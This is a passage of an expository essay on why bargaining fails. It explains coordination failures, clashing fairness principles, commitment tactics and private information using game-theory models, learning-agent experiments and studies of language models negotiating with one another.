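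The theory can avoid the conclusion that many deals are equilibria, but only under demanding assumptions. Even under those assumptions, it gives little reason to deny that mismatched expectations cause impasses. Agreement is nearly certain under Nash's smoothing and immediate in Rubinstein's model. If two fully informed parties in either setting ended with nothing, at least one must have departed from the predicted strategy, and the other must have failed to anticipate it.

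### Two principles and a total of 120

The calculations help the parties agree even less when their positions differ. Suppose Ann has a standing offer elsewhere worth $40, which she loses if she deals with Ben. Her disagreement payoff is $40, Ben's is $0, and the surplus is $60.

Ann uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains. If her share is x, she gains x − 40 and Ben gains 100 − x. The product is largest at x = 70, where each gains $30, so she demands $70. Ben thinks that two people who can share $100 should divide it equally, so he demands $50. The demands total $120, so there is no deal, and Ann is left with her $40 while Ben gets nothing. Each would have been better off accepting the other's division.

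This is the strongest kind of case for failed coordination. Each party followed a recognised principle and may have expected the other to reason the same way. Neither had to be trying to exploit the other for them to reach an impasse.

Formal rules can support either party's division, so Ben has not necessarily made a mistake by ignoring Ann's offer. Most of the rules favour Ann. The 70–30 division gives both parties equal gains and is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. A rule that maximises the total doesn't favour either division, because every efficient split adds up to $100. Ben's equal division maximises the payoff of whoever gets less, if one counts what each party ends up with rather than what each gains.

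Rubinstein's model also gives Ben some support. Suppose Ann can leave for her $40 whenever she refuses one of Ben's offers. With a discount factor of 0.9, refusing and making a counter-offer is worth about $47.40 to her, so her threat to leave for $40 is not credible and the split stays close to even. But if the main danger is that the talks collapse against both parties' wishes and leave Ann with her $40, a similar model leads to a split of roughly 70–30 in her favor. Two experts who agree on every number could therefore disagree about the right split.

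There is also no obvious way to rank the rules, because preferring one means deciding which flaws matter least. Stastny and colleagues compare four rules on five properties that theorists consider attractive, and none has all five. Under the Nash solution, for instance, a party can end up worse off because the available deals have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution avoids this, but its result can change when a deal that nobody was going to choose is removed. Rules that equalise gains or maximise the total give a different result if one party's payoffs are measured on a different scale.

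### Learning agents with different principles

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when developers separately build such principles into AI agents. Their simplest case is the concert game, where Bach gives the two agents payoffs of 4 and 1, Stravinsky gives them 2 each, and different principles favour different concerts.

Agents learned to play this game repeatedly, along with a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games in which agents collect coins on a grid. The experiment then compared agents that had trained together (self-play) with agents that had trained separately (cross-play). The score ranges from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for a result that is optimal under at least one of the experiment's principles. Agents therefore lose nothing by aiming for one of these optimal results rather than another, as long as they both aim for the same one.

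Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat. They learned to cooperate by maximising either the total payoff or a measure that penalises inequality, and they punished partners who seemed to be cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, agents generally still cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In the bargaining games, playing with such partners lowered the score slightly when both agents maximised the same measure and sharply when they maximised different ones.

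Other agents had no explicit principle and used LOLA, a method in which each learner takes into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. In the concert game, some pairs learned to attend Bach and others Stravinsky, and agents from different pairs then failed to meet. This may be the purest case of failed coordination in the experiments, because nobody had told the agents to prefer one kind of fairness over another.

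Stastny and colleagues also built norm-adaptive agents, which accept more than one principle. Such an agent starts with one principle from its list. If its partner seems to be following another principle on that list, the agent draws again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its principles. In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principle in common.

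The table gives the scores from the second coin game, which combines bargaining with a temptation to cheat.

| | Partner accepts total only | Partner accepts equality only | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Agent accepts equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Agent accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored only 0.12, but making one agent flexible raised this to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one. Two agents with different principles scored 0.92 when they swapped roles. The rules of the game suggest why. The agents maximise the total by always collecting certain coins together, which benefits one of them more. Under a principle of equality, the less favoured agent can take some coins alone. If the favoured agent cares only about the total, it probably punishes this as cheating. If each agent instead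 holds the principle that favours its partner, neither does anything the other would punish. In this game, different principles seem to have ruined cooperation only when each agent's principle favoured itself.

Flexible agents can also be exploited. An agent that accepts either principle will follow equality if its partner accepts only equality. A developer who knows that other agents are flexible can therefore gain by building one that accepts only the principle the developer prefers.

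Stastny and colleagues prove that other agents face this trade-off too. In the concert game, suppose one agent plays a strategy from an equilibrium at Bach, the other plays one from an equilibrium at Stravinsky, and each prefers its own concert. The agent that prefers Bach can't average more than 2 per round. If it could, it would do better against its partner by playing for Bach than by going along with Stravinsky, and Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, the other agent can't average more than 1. Each concert would give more than this to the agent that prefers it and no less to the other, so a fair coin toss between the two would leave both better off. An agent designed to do better against a wider range of partners must give up its equilibrium strategy, and a partner can then exploit it.

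These are early results from small learning agents. The design made coordination easier in one respect, because the agents knew each other's payoffs. The design may also have exaggerated the difference between principles. In the concert game, some agents trained to maximise the total learned to attend Stravinsky instead, and Stastny and colleagues discarded them. This was reasonable for testing a clash of principles, but it means the results don't show how often separately trained agents would clash.

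### Fairness in language models

No one seems to have published an equivalent experiment that pairs language models following different principles of fairness. But research since 2025 suggests that models have tendencies that could cause or prevent a clash between such principles.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over shared resources that they needed for different projects. Both models asked for the same amount in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of these equal splits coincided with a worse outcome than the pair could have reached. Equal splits occurred in 15.9 per cent of rounds for Sonnet 4.5 and 10.7 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, but this difference in frequency doesn't show that the models hold different principles. The result suggests that a focal point such as an equal split can lead two models to agree on a poor deal. They avoid an impasse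 but still lose part of the surplus, because neither finds out what the other needs.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people conceded out of fairness and language models accepted most offers, while programs that calculated the best move often refused. A model that accepts most offers will rarely reach an impasse, whatever its standard of fairness.

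*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites Bhattacharya and colleagues, who found that fairness in language model bargaining emerges from pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. If developers use similar text, their models may share an idea of fairness without anyone planning it, which would make normative disagreement less likely than it was among Stastny and colleagues' agents. But the same paper cites Mouri Zadeh Khaki and Choi, who found that models violate fairness more often when prompted to pursue rewards aggressively. A principal may therefore be able to change its agent's idea of fairness with a few lines of instruction.

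### Principles that pay

The most serious objection to the coordination argument is that a party may adopt a principle because it gives that party more money. Ann prefers the rule that gives her $70 and Ben $30, and Ben prefers the rule that gives them $50 each. Both may be sincere, but each person's principle also gives that person the larger of their two possible shares.

If each party can choose its principle, the choice is itself a bargaining game. In the table below, Ann's payoff comes first.

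| | Ben uses Nash's solution and asks for 30 | Ben uses equal division and asks for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann uses Nash's solution and asks for 70** | 70, 30 | 40, 0 |
| **Ann uses equal division and asks for 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |

It is an equilibrium for both parties to follow Nash's solution, and another for both to follow equal division. Ann prefers the first and Ben the second. This is the problem they had in the original $100 game, except that they now make incompatible demands by choosing incompatible principles. If each chose a principle because it would bring them more money, normative disagreement is a conflict over shares in another form.

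Schelling saw that focal points are open to the same manipulation. He suggested that a bargainer's skill may lie in making a favourable outcome prominent before the formal negotiation begins. A bargainer who can't do that can add irrelevant information to make an unfavourable outcome less obvious. In his tax problem, the richer person paid $15 when only the incomes were given but $12.50 when they were listed among other facts, so the richer person would have had good reason to bring up family size. He also noted that the members of UNRRA, a United Nations relief agency, agreed to contribute a simple 1 per cent of national product, the formula the United States preferred.

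The objection does not apply to all normative disagreement. Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents failed to meet even though nobody had chosen a principle for them. Two concertgoers can also miss each other because each generously goes to the concert the other prefers. Even parties who chose their principles for gain would rather have switched than ended up with nothing, so their expectations still failed to match.

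But the objection does weaken the inference that a demand based on a principle isn't self-serving. If Ben had the $40 offer instead of Ann, Nash's solution would give Ann $30 and equal division would give her $50. If Ann then argued for equal division, that would suggest she had demanded $70 more because she wanted the money than because she accepted Nash's solution.

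## The argument that an impasse is conflict over shares

A party can adopt a fairness principle because it pays, and it can also demand more without any principle at all. Someone who thinks that Ann and Ben lost the $100 through rivalry can argue as follows:

1. A party that demands more knows that it raises the risk of no deal.
2. It accepts the risk for the chance of a larger share.
3. If both parties preferred the same deal, neither would have a reason to take this risk.
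4. Therefore, the impasse follows from their rivalry and not from confusion.

Clifton's case of incompatible commitments fits this description. Ann asks for $60 because she thinks Ben will probably ask for $40. She knowingly accepts the risk of getting nothing if he asks for $60 too, a gamble that the two drivers on the narrow road don't have.

But Ben may have reasoned the same way. If each side demanded $60 because it expected the other to ask for $40, both were wrong about the other, and the impasse looks like confusion after all. The argument therefore needs cases in which parties with accurate beliefs still reach an impasse. Economists have found some that involve the tactics bargainers use to commit themselves to their demands.

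### The power to bind oneself

Schelling's 1956 essay is about the "distributional" side of bargaining, where a better bargain for one party means less for the other. He separated this from the "efficiency" side, where the parties look for changes that help both. In distributional bargaining, each party knows that the other would rather concede than lose the deal, so a demand alone has little effect, and a bargainer needs a commitment that the other party can see.

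In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 with the forfeit, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets the house at that price because he made paying more a worse option for himself.

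Union leaders who want a wage of $2 and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. Management then knows that the leaders can't accept $1.60 without risking their jobs.

Schelling also imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer binding. If Ann and Ben lived there and bargained face to face, whoever first said "$90, cross my heart" would get $90, and the other would take $10. If they bargained by post instead, and each letter bound its writer on signing, they might both sign before either letter arrived, knowing the risk, and then neither could accept the other's terms. The rivalry is equally strong in both cases, but it leads to an impasse only when they bargain by post.

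Schelling's observations give some support to the claim that bargainers know the risk. He noted that parties who both fear a stalemate from public commitments may agree to negotiate in secret, which would be pointless if they didn't see the danger. But he warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone made such a commitment deliberately, by intuition or by accident, so a union leader's defiant speech is weak evidence that the leader knowingly risked an impasse.

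### Demands that may be hard to withdraw

Crawford (1982) formalized Schelling's account in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. At this stage, they know only how likely various losses from backing down are. If their demands are incompatible, each learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer.

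The general version was too hard to solve, so Crawford focused on the case in which a party loses either nothing by backing down or so much that it will never do so. He found that if the large loss is unlikely enough, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement.

Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reproduces this result in a simpler version that fits the $100 game. If both parties back down, each gets what the other offered, plus half of the remainder. Suppose each independently has a 20 per cent chance of facing the high cost of backing down. Ben demands $50, and Ann considers demanding $60 instead of $50. If she demands $60, each will back down when doing so costs nothing, because holding out would earn less on average.

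| Who can back down | Chance | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | $55 | $45 |
| Only Ben | 16% | $60 | $40 |
| Only Ann | 16% | $50 | $50 |
| Neither | 4% | $0 | $0 |

Ann averages $52.80, which is $2.80 more than an even split would give her. Ben averages $43.20, which is $6.80 less. The remaining $4 is the average loss from the cases in which both are stuck. Ann therefore gains by demanding $60, although she knows exactly how often that demand will leave them both with nothing. The even split is not an equilibrium because she gains by departing from it.

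An earlier draft by Dutta derives an equilibrium for this game in which both parties demand $60 at these odds. Each averages $48, compared with the $40 it would get by asking only for what the other has left. They reach an impasse 4 per cent of the time. This equilibrium explains why Ann and Ben both demanded $60 without assuming that either misjudged the other.

A greater danger of getting stuck can make the parties more careful. If the chance of a high cost were 60 per cent, demanding $60 against Ben's $50 would bring Ann only $35.20 on average, less than the $50 she would get from an even split, and the even split would be an equilibrium. But there would also be an equilibrium in which both demand $80 and lose everything 36 per cent of the time. Dutta shows that an equilibrium with disagreement exists whatever the chance of a high cost. When commitments are likely to hold, whether the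 parties clash therefore depends on which equilibrium they play, which is again a problem of coordination.

In Dutta's version, disagreement occurs even when both parties learn both costs before they decide whether to back down. His example is Anna Hazare, an anti-corruption campaigner who made public demands about a bill that the Indian government opposed. When the two sides took their positions, neither could be sure how the public would react. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare had a great many supporters to disappoint, while the government had less to lose by retreating. The government eventually backed down, so this case did not end in an impasse.

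### Why both sides try to commit

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a more pessimistic result in 2008. As Dutta describes their model, each party can attempt a commitment that succeeds with a fixed probability, and must back down if the attempt fails. In equilibrium, both parties demand the entire surplus.

Suppose that attempts to commit succeed half the time, and that the parties split the $100 evenly if neither is committed. Ben tries to commit to demanding all of it. If he succeeds, Ann gets nothing, whatever she does. If he fails, she gets $50 if she hasn't tried to commit herself, and an equal chance of $100 or $50 if she has. Trying therefore raises her average from $25 to $37.50. The same is true for Ben, so both try, and a quarter of the time both succeed and lose the whole $100.

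According to Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, the result requires irreversible commitments that the parties can attempt only before they negotiate, that cost little and that may fail. In their own model, commitments lapse after every round, as when a principal gives its negotiator new limits after each failed meeting, and the parties agree at once. If a round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10 per cent and commitments cost almost nothing, the division approaches $47.40 for the party that makes the first offer and $52.60 for the other. This reverses the split in Rubinstein's model, but almost none of the surplus is wasted.

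Dutta objects to the fixed probability of success. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100. Ann demands $90, Ben demands $60, and backing down would cost either of them $20. If Ben gave in, he would get the $10 Ann left him and pay $20, so he would rather have no deal. Ann would rather concede than have no deal, because she would get $40 and pay $20. By asking for more, Ann has strengthened Ben's commitment instead of her own.

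This effect can eliminate disagreement. Dutta finds that the parties never disagree in equilibrium if they face the same cost, which can be anything from zero to more than the whole surplus, and each observes it with a very small error. The same is true when their costs are independent, if high costs are likely enough. Without the small error, disagreement can occur even when the costs are identical.

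In *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, Dutta (2012) instead assumes that both parties know the costs from the start and that a larger concession costs more. They then divide the surplus without waste in every equilibrium where neither randomises. If each dollar conceded costs an additional $1, either party's share can be anywhere from about $33 to $67. If it costs an additional $9, the range narrows to about $47 to $53. The ability to commit still determines who gets more. For example, if both costs are extremely high but Ben's is twice Ann's, he gets about two-thirds.

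When the parties can try again after a failed round, disagreement may only delay a deal. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. He represents their familiarity by ruling out plans that both would want to renegotiate. Without this restriction, the parties may start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) study commitments that last for a random length of time. The parties begin with incompatible offers and agree once one party's commitment has worn off. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

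The parties in all these models want larger shares, but only some of the models produce an impasse. The parties try to make commitments because they are competing over shares. Whether they lose the surplus also depends on how long commitments last, whether commitments can fail, and whether a greedier demand makes the other side less willing to concede.

### The gap between the shares

Ann and Ben can also clash with accurate beliefs when neither can commit to anything, as in the equilibrium where each randomises between 30 and 70. The same reasoning works for any low share, l, below 50 and the matching high share, 100 − l. If the other party makes the high demand with probability p, the two demands bring in the same amount on average when

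(1 − p)(100 − l) = l, so p = 1 − l/(100 − l).

In the symmetric equilibrium, each party makes the high demand with this probability. Both do so with probability p², and then they get nothing.

In *Splitting a Pie*, Connell and Rasmusen work out two variations. In one, the parties can also ask for any amount between the low and high shares. In the other, they can ask only for the low or high share, but if their demands total $100 or less, they split the whole $100 in proportion to those demands. The table gives the impasse rates for all three versions.

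| Possible shares | Chance that each makes the high demand (basic game) | Impasse in the basic game | Impasse if any demand in between is allowed | Impasse with proportional sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/55 | 18% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 40/60 | 33% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| 25/75 | 67% | 44% | 36% | 25% |
| 10/90 | 89% | 79% | 76% | 64% |

Impasse rates differ between versions of the game, but in each they rise steeply with the gap between the two amounts a party can ask for. In the basic game, a party that can ask for only $10 or $90 will ask for $90 unless the other is very likely to do the same. Each party averages l, the smaller amount, so at 10/90 the pair averages $20 out of a possible $100. Impasses account for nearly all of the $80 loss. At 45/55 the average loss is $10, and most of it comes from pairs in which both ask for $45 and leave $10 unclaimed.

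This calculation is good evidence for the conflict reading because only the gap between the shares changes from row to row. In every row, the parties know each other's odds exactly and have no means of coordinating, so a lack of information can't explain why they fail 3 per cent of the time in one row and 79 per cent in another.

But the odds don't measure how greedy each party is. Suppose the shares are $40 and $60, and Ann will get a $30 bonus if she obtains the $60, so that a successful high demand is now worth $90 to her. To keep her indifferent, Ben must make his high demand 56 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. Ann's odds stay the same, because they depend on Ben's payoffs. In equilibrium, her stronger motive therefore makes Ben more aggressive, which is not how most people would expect rivals to behave.

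Laboratory evidence only partly supports the calculation. *Behavioural Economics* (Crawford, 2013), a set of lecture slides, reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which two people bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. If the two didn't agree by a deadline, both got nothing. Between 8 and 33 per cent of pairs failed to agree, depending on what they knew.

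When both bargainers knew the prizes, they had two obvious ways to divide the tickets. They could take 50 each, or they could equalise their expected winnings by giving 80 to the person with the $5 prize. If they could demand only these amounts, the same kind of calculation would give an impasse rate of 22.5 per cent. Roth proposed an explanation of this type, and its predictions were close to the observed frequencies. According to Crawford, however, a later and more comprehensive experiment showed that it did not fully explain how the frequency of disagreement varied.

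Crawford's slides also place a coordination problem "at the heart" of bargaining, although his 1982 model is one of the main sources for the view that an impasse is conflict over shares. The two views are compatible, because whether a gamble for a larger share succeeds depends on what the other party does.

### A coin both can see

Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same coin toss before they write their demands. On heads, Ann asks for the high share and Ben for the low one, and on tails they do the reverse. Both outcomes lead to an efficient equilibrium, so neither player can gain by ignoring the coin if the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

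With the coin, Ann and Ben always reach a deal, and each averages $50 at every gap. Their rivalry is as strong as before, since at 10/90 the loser of the toss still gets $80 less than the winner. The lack of a shared signal therefore also helped cause the impasses.

| | No coin | Coin both can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Only a 50/50 split possible** | 0% impasse | 0% impasse |
| **Shares of 10 and 90** | 79% impasse | 0% impasse |

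Either closing the gap or adding the coin would prevent every impasse in the bottom left cell, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 50 of the 79 percentage points to rivalry and 29 to the missing coin. Calling the failure a hybrid is accurate if it means that both causes are necessary, but not if it means that conflict accounts for part of the failure and miscoordination for the rest.

One can still measure the effect of changing one cause while holding the other fixed. Moving from shares of 10/90 to 40/60 reduces the impasse rate from 79 to 11 per cent when there is no coin, but makes no difference when there is one.

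Other failures need only one of the two causes. If the two drivers on the narrow road each pick a side at random, they crash half the time even though their interests don't conflict. In the example with commitments that succeed half the time, the conflict over shares is enough. Attempting to commit raises Ann's average from $50 to $75 if Ben makes no attempt, and from $25 to $37.50 if he makes one. She would therefore gain by attempting even if a coin toss assigned the attempt to Ben. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the parties would both attempt to commit even if each knew what the other would do.

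The parties may also disagree about the coin toss. Ann could insist on a coin that favours her, or commit before the toss to demanding $90. Experimental evidence suggests that people make less use of shared signals when their interests clash. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* tested cues that had no bearing on the payoffs but could help two players choose the same deal. The cues had little effect when players knew only their own payoffs, because they let those payoffs influence their choices even though this could not help them coordinate. When players had no exact information about payoffs, the cues helped more, but still less than they did without a conflict of interest. An agreed coin toss would probably do better, since each party would know exactly what to demand.

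### States that want a common standard

In international politics, states often all want a common rule but disagree about which one. One example in Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) is the radio spectrum. States that broadcast on the same frequencies interfere with each other, so all of them gain from a common allocation, but different allocations favour different states. Krasner argued that scholars had paid too much attention to how states reach the Pareto frontier and too little to which point on it they choose.

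In his account, states used power to settle that choice. They used it to decide who could take part, who wrote the rules and what the others would get if they refused. But where states needed to coordinate, they created common rules, so his cases are better evidence of conflict over shares than of impasse.

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains how such a conflict can hold up a deal. Fearon objected to sorting international problems into coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas, because states usually have to bargain over the terms of a deal and then enforce it. He argued that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to hold out for favourable terms, because those terms will pay off for longer. Many scholars had argued that this expectation makes cooperation easier, since each state can later punish the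 other for cheating, and Fearon accepted that it helps with enforcement.

He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out until one gives in. Suppose a treaty would produce $100 million a year, with $60 million going to the state that holds out longer and $40 million to the other. Until one gives in, both get nothing. If the states discount future income by 10 per cent a year, the extra $20 million a year is worth $200 million today. Each state is indifferent between waiting and giving in if the other gives in at a rate of 20 per cent a year, because 20 per cent of $200 million equals the $40 million a year it loses by waiting. In the equilibrium where both give in at this rate, the average delay is two and a half years.

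If the states discount the future by only 5 per cent a year, the average delay doubles to five years. A wider gap between the shares also prolongs the dispute. With shares of $75 million and $25 million and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average delay is ten years.

Two evenly matched states would both do better to toss a coin on the first day than to hold out, but a state confident of outlasting its rival has no reason to accept even odds.

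## Failed deals caused by private information

Both states in Fearon's model know what their treaty is worth. In most sales, neither side knows how much the other values the item, so they may not know whether a deal would benefit them both.

Suppose Ann owns a bicycle that Ben wants to buy. Ann's value is the lowest price she would accept, and Ben's is the highest he would pay. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100.

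### Correct refusals

If Ann values her bicycle at $60 and Ben values it at $40, no price suits both, and they are right not to trade. If Ann values it at $40 and Ben at $60, a trade would create a surplus of $20, and failing to agree on one is an impasse. An observer who sees only that they didn't trade can't tell which case occurred, and Ann and Ben may not be able to either.

A low deal rate is therefore not always a sign of bad bargaining. If many sellers and buyers have values like these and meet at random, the seller has the higher value in half the pairs. Deals between those pairs would destroy value, so a marketplace in which every pair made a deal would be worse than one in which only the other half did.

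### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

An ideal procedure would lead to a trade whenever Ben values the bicycle more than Ann does, and at no other time. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such procedure exists under these conditions:

- Each party knows their own value, but only the odds of each possible value for the other.
- The two values are independent, and each could fall anywhere within a known range.
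- The two ranges overlap.
- Both parties can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it.
- No outsider contributes money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that the parties care only about their average gain and play an equilibrium.

The result covers haggling, sealed offers, mediation and any other procedure. To prove it for all of them, Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask both parties for their values, work out what each would have done in that game, and impose the same outcome. If Ann could gain by lying to the coordinator, she could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which both parties report their values honestly.

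The coordinator has to give Ann and Ben a reason to report their values honestly. If the coordinator set the price halfway between the two reports, Ann could raise it by overstating her value. To prevent this, the coordinator could pay Ann whatever Ben says the bicycle is worth to him, and charge Ben whatever Ann says it is worth to her. Neither could then improve their price by lying. But with values of $40 and $60, Ann would receive $60 and Ben would pay $40, so someone else would have to supply the missing $20, which is the entire surplus. The subsidy would average about $16.70 per pair, counting pairs that shouldn't trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

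Private information does not always prevent worthwhile trades. If Ann's value were always below $50 and Ben's always above it, they could trade at $50 every time. Every worthwhile trade can also happen when the ranges overlap, if only a few values are possible. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3. With a fixed price of $2, the $1 seller trades with the $3 buyer, and no other pair has anything to gain from trading. But some worthwhile trades will be lost if every value in between also has some chance of occurring, however small.

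### Sealed offers with hidden values

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple procedure that shows how the loss arises. Ann and Ben each submit a sealed price. If Ben's bid is at least as high as Ann's ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise Ann keeps the bicycle.

Measure values on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100, and call Ann's value a and Ben's b. In one equilibrium, they follow these rules:

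Ann's ask = (2/3)a + 1/4

Ben's bid = (2/3)b + 1/12

Suppose Ann's value is $40. Under the rule, she asks for $51.67. Ben's bids are spread evenly between $8.33 and $75, so he meets her price 35 per cent of the time. Asking for another dollar would raise the sale price by 50 cents in those cases, a gain of 17.5 cents on average. It would also add a 1.5 per cent chance of losing a sale that would have made her $11.67, an average cost of 17.5 cents. She therefore can't do better by asking for slightly more or less. If she asked for her true value of $40, she would sell more often, but her average profit would be only $4.59, compared with $6.13 at $51.67.

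If Ben's value is $60, similar reasoning leads him to bid $48.33. The offers don't meet, and they lose the $20 surplus.

More generally, they trade only if (2/3)b + 1/12 is at least (2/3)a + 1/4. This simplifies to b − a ≥ 1/4, so Ben's value must exceed Ann's by at least $25.

This rule prevents 7/16 of worthwhile trades, about 44 per cent. In a square with Ann's value along one side and Ben's along the other, the pairs of values at which they should trade fill a triangle whose two equal sides have length 1. The pairs at which they do trade fill a smaller triangle of the same shape, with equal sides of length 3/4. Its area is therefore (3/4)², or 9/16, of the larger one's.

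The share of the possible gains lost is much smaller than the share of trades lost, because the missing trades are the least valuable. The average surplus is 1/3 in the larger triangle and 1/4 plus a third of 3/4, or 1/2, in the smaller one. The parties keep 9/16 × 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent.

Of 100 random pairs of a buyer and a seller, about 28 trade, 50 correctly refuse because the seller values the good more than the buyer does, and 22 reach an impasse even though both could gain from trading. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that, with these values, no bargaining procedure that meets their conditions has an equilibrium with larger average gains.

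People can learn to bargain roughly according to Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. In the two laboratory experiments in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), participants played 50 rounds each, and their bids and asks agreed well with the equilibrium.

### Neither confusion nor rivalry alone

These impasses are hard to describe as failed coordination. Neither Ann nor Ben made a mistake, and their offers of $51.67 and $48.33 belong to the same equilibrium. Each knew exactly how the other's offer depended on the other's value.

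The same game can also produce a real mismatch. In another equilibrium, Ann and Ben both treat $50 as the only acceptable price, and each names a price that rules out a deal when $50 doesn't suit them. Suppose Ann values the bicycle at $40 and follows Chatterjee and Samuelson's rule, while Ben values it at $80 and follows the $50 rule. She asks for $51.67, he bids $50, and they lose a surplus of $40. They would have traded if both had followed the same rule, whichever one it was. This impasse is miscoordination, though the two offers look much like those of the pair who played the same equilibrium.

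Conflict over shares is the better explanation. Ann asks for more than her value to get a better price, and accepts a greater risk of no sale. Ben offers less than his value for the same reason. If their interests in the price didn't conflict, neither would have a reason to do this. Suppose they ran two branches of one shop and divided all profits equally. Each would still know something the other didn't, but they could tell each other what the bicycle would earn at their branch and send it to the one where it would earn more.

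If both values were known, rivalry over the price would not make a loss unavoidable, because some equilibria, such as both naming $50, lead to a trade. When values are hidden, every equilibrium wastes some of the gains. An unavoidable loss therefore requires both hidden values and rivalry over the price. Crawford's model of commitment is similar, except that the parties hide how much they would lose by backing down instead of their values.

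Fixing the price in advance would end the contest over it but would not recover the loss. If Ann and Ben could trade only at $50, neither would gain by exaggerating. But they would make only half of the worthwhile trades and keep 75 per cent of the gains, which is worse than with sealed offers, because the price could not adjust to their values. If Ann's value were $60 and Ben's $90, for example, they could not trade because Ann would refuse $50. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that the loss from fixing the price is at most half of the possible gains if the median seller's value is below the median buyer's.

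Talking wouldn't necessarily help either. Ann could tell Ben that the bicycle is worth $40 to her, but unlike the drivers on the narrow road, she has a reason to lie. Ann and Ben would each need a way to verify what the other says.

### Two standards of efficiency

Once both values are known, it is clear that a seller who values the good at $40 and a buyer who values it at $60 wasted a $20 gain by failing to trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite call a procedure ex post efficient if it leads to a trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. Sealed offers are not ex post efficient because they can fail to produce a trade in cases like this one.

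A fairer test may be whether any procedure could have done better on average, given what the parties knew. None could here, because any set of instructions that both parties would follow loses at least as much on average. For example, a coordinator could try to get the $40 and $60 pair to trade by telling Ann to ask for less when her value is $40, but she would have a reason to disobey.

By the first standard, 44 per cent of worthwhile negotiations in this example fail, while by the second the procedure performs perfectly. The choice of standard also affects whether the lost $20 counts as a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense. It does if the Pareto frontier includes everything that an all-knowing planner could arrange. It doesn't if the frontier includes only the average results that some workable procedure could achieve, because sealed offers reach that frontier.

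Private information also offers a way around the Hicks paradox, because a theory can predict that 44 per cent of worthwhile deals will fail without identifying which ones. Ann and Ben therefore can't use the prediction to settle in advance.

### Language models haggling over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models played a longer version of the sealed-offer game. A buyer and a seller negotiated over a cheap item such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played against itself in 320 trials. The trials were divided equally among four conditions, in which both sides knew both values, only the seller did, only the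 buyer did, or each knew only its own.

Unlike in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, the buyer's and seller's ranges of values in this design didn't overlap. For rice, the seller's value was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem therefore doesn't apply. A deal was always worthwhile, and a price of $2.10 always suited both sides, so ending without a deal was never correct and private information never made an impasse unavoidable.

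The models reached a deal in 97.5 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the model and what each side knew. These rates imply 11 failures in 1,600 trials, with two in the 400 trials where both sides knew both values and nine in the other 1,200. Theory allows no failures, so there were slightly more than expected, but too few to show that hidden values made a difference.

The cause of these failures is also unclear. Opus 4.7 accounted for five of the 11 and took the most rounds to agree, so it may have held out too long. But GPT-5.5 took nearly as many rounds and never failed.

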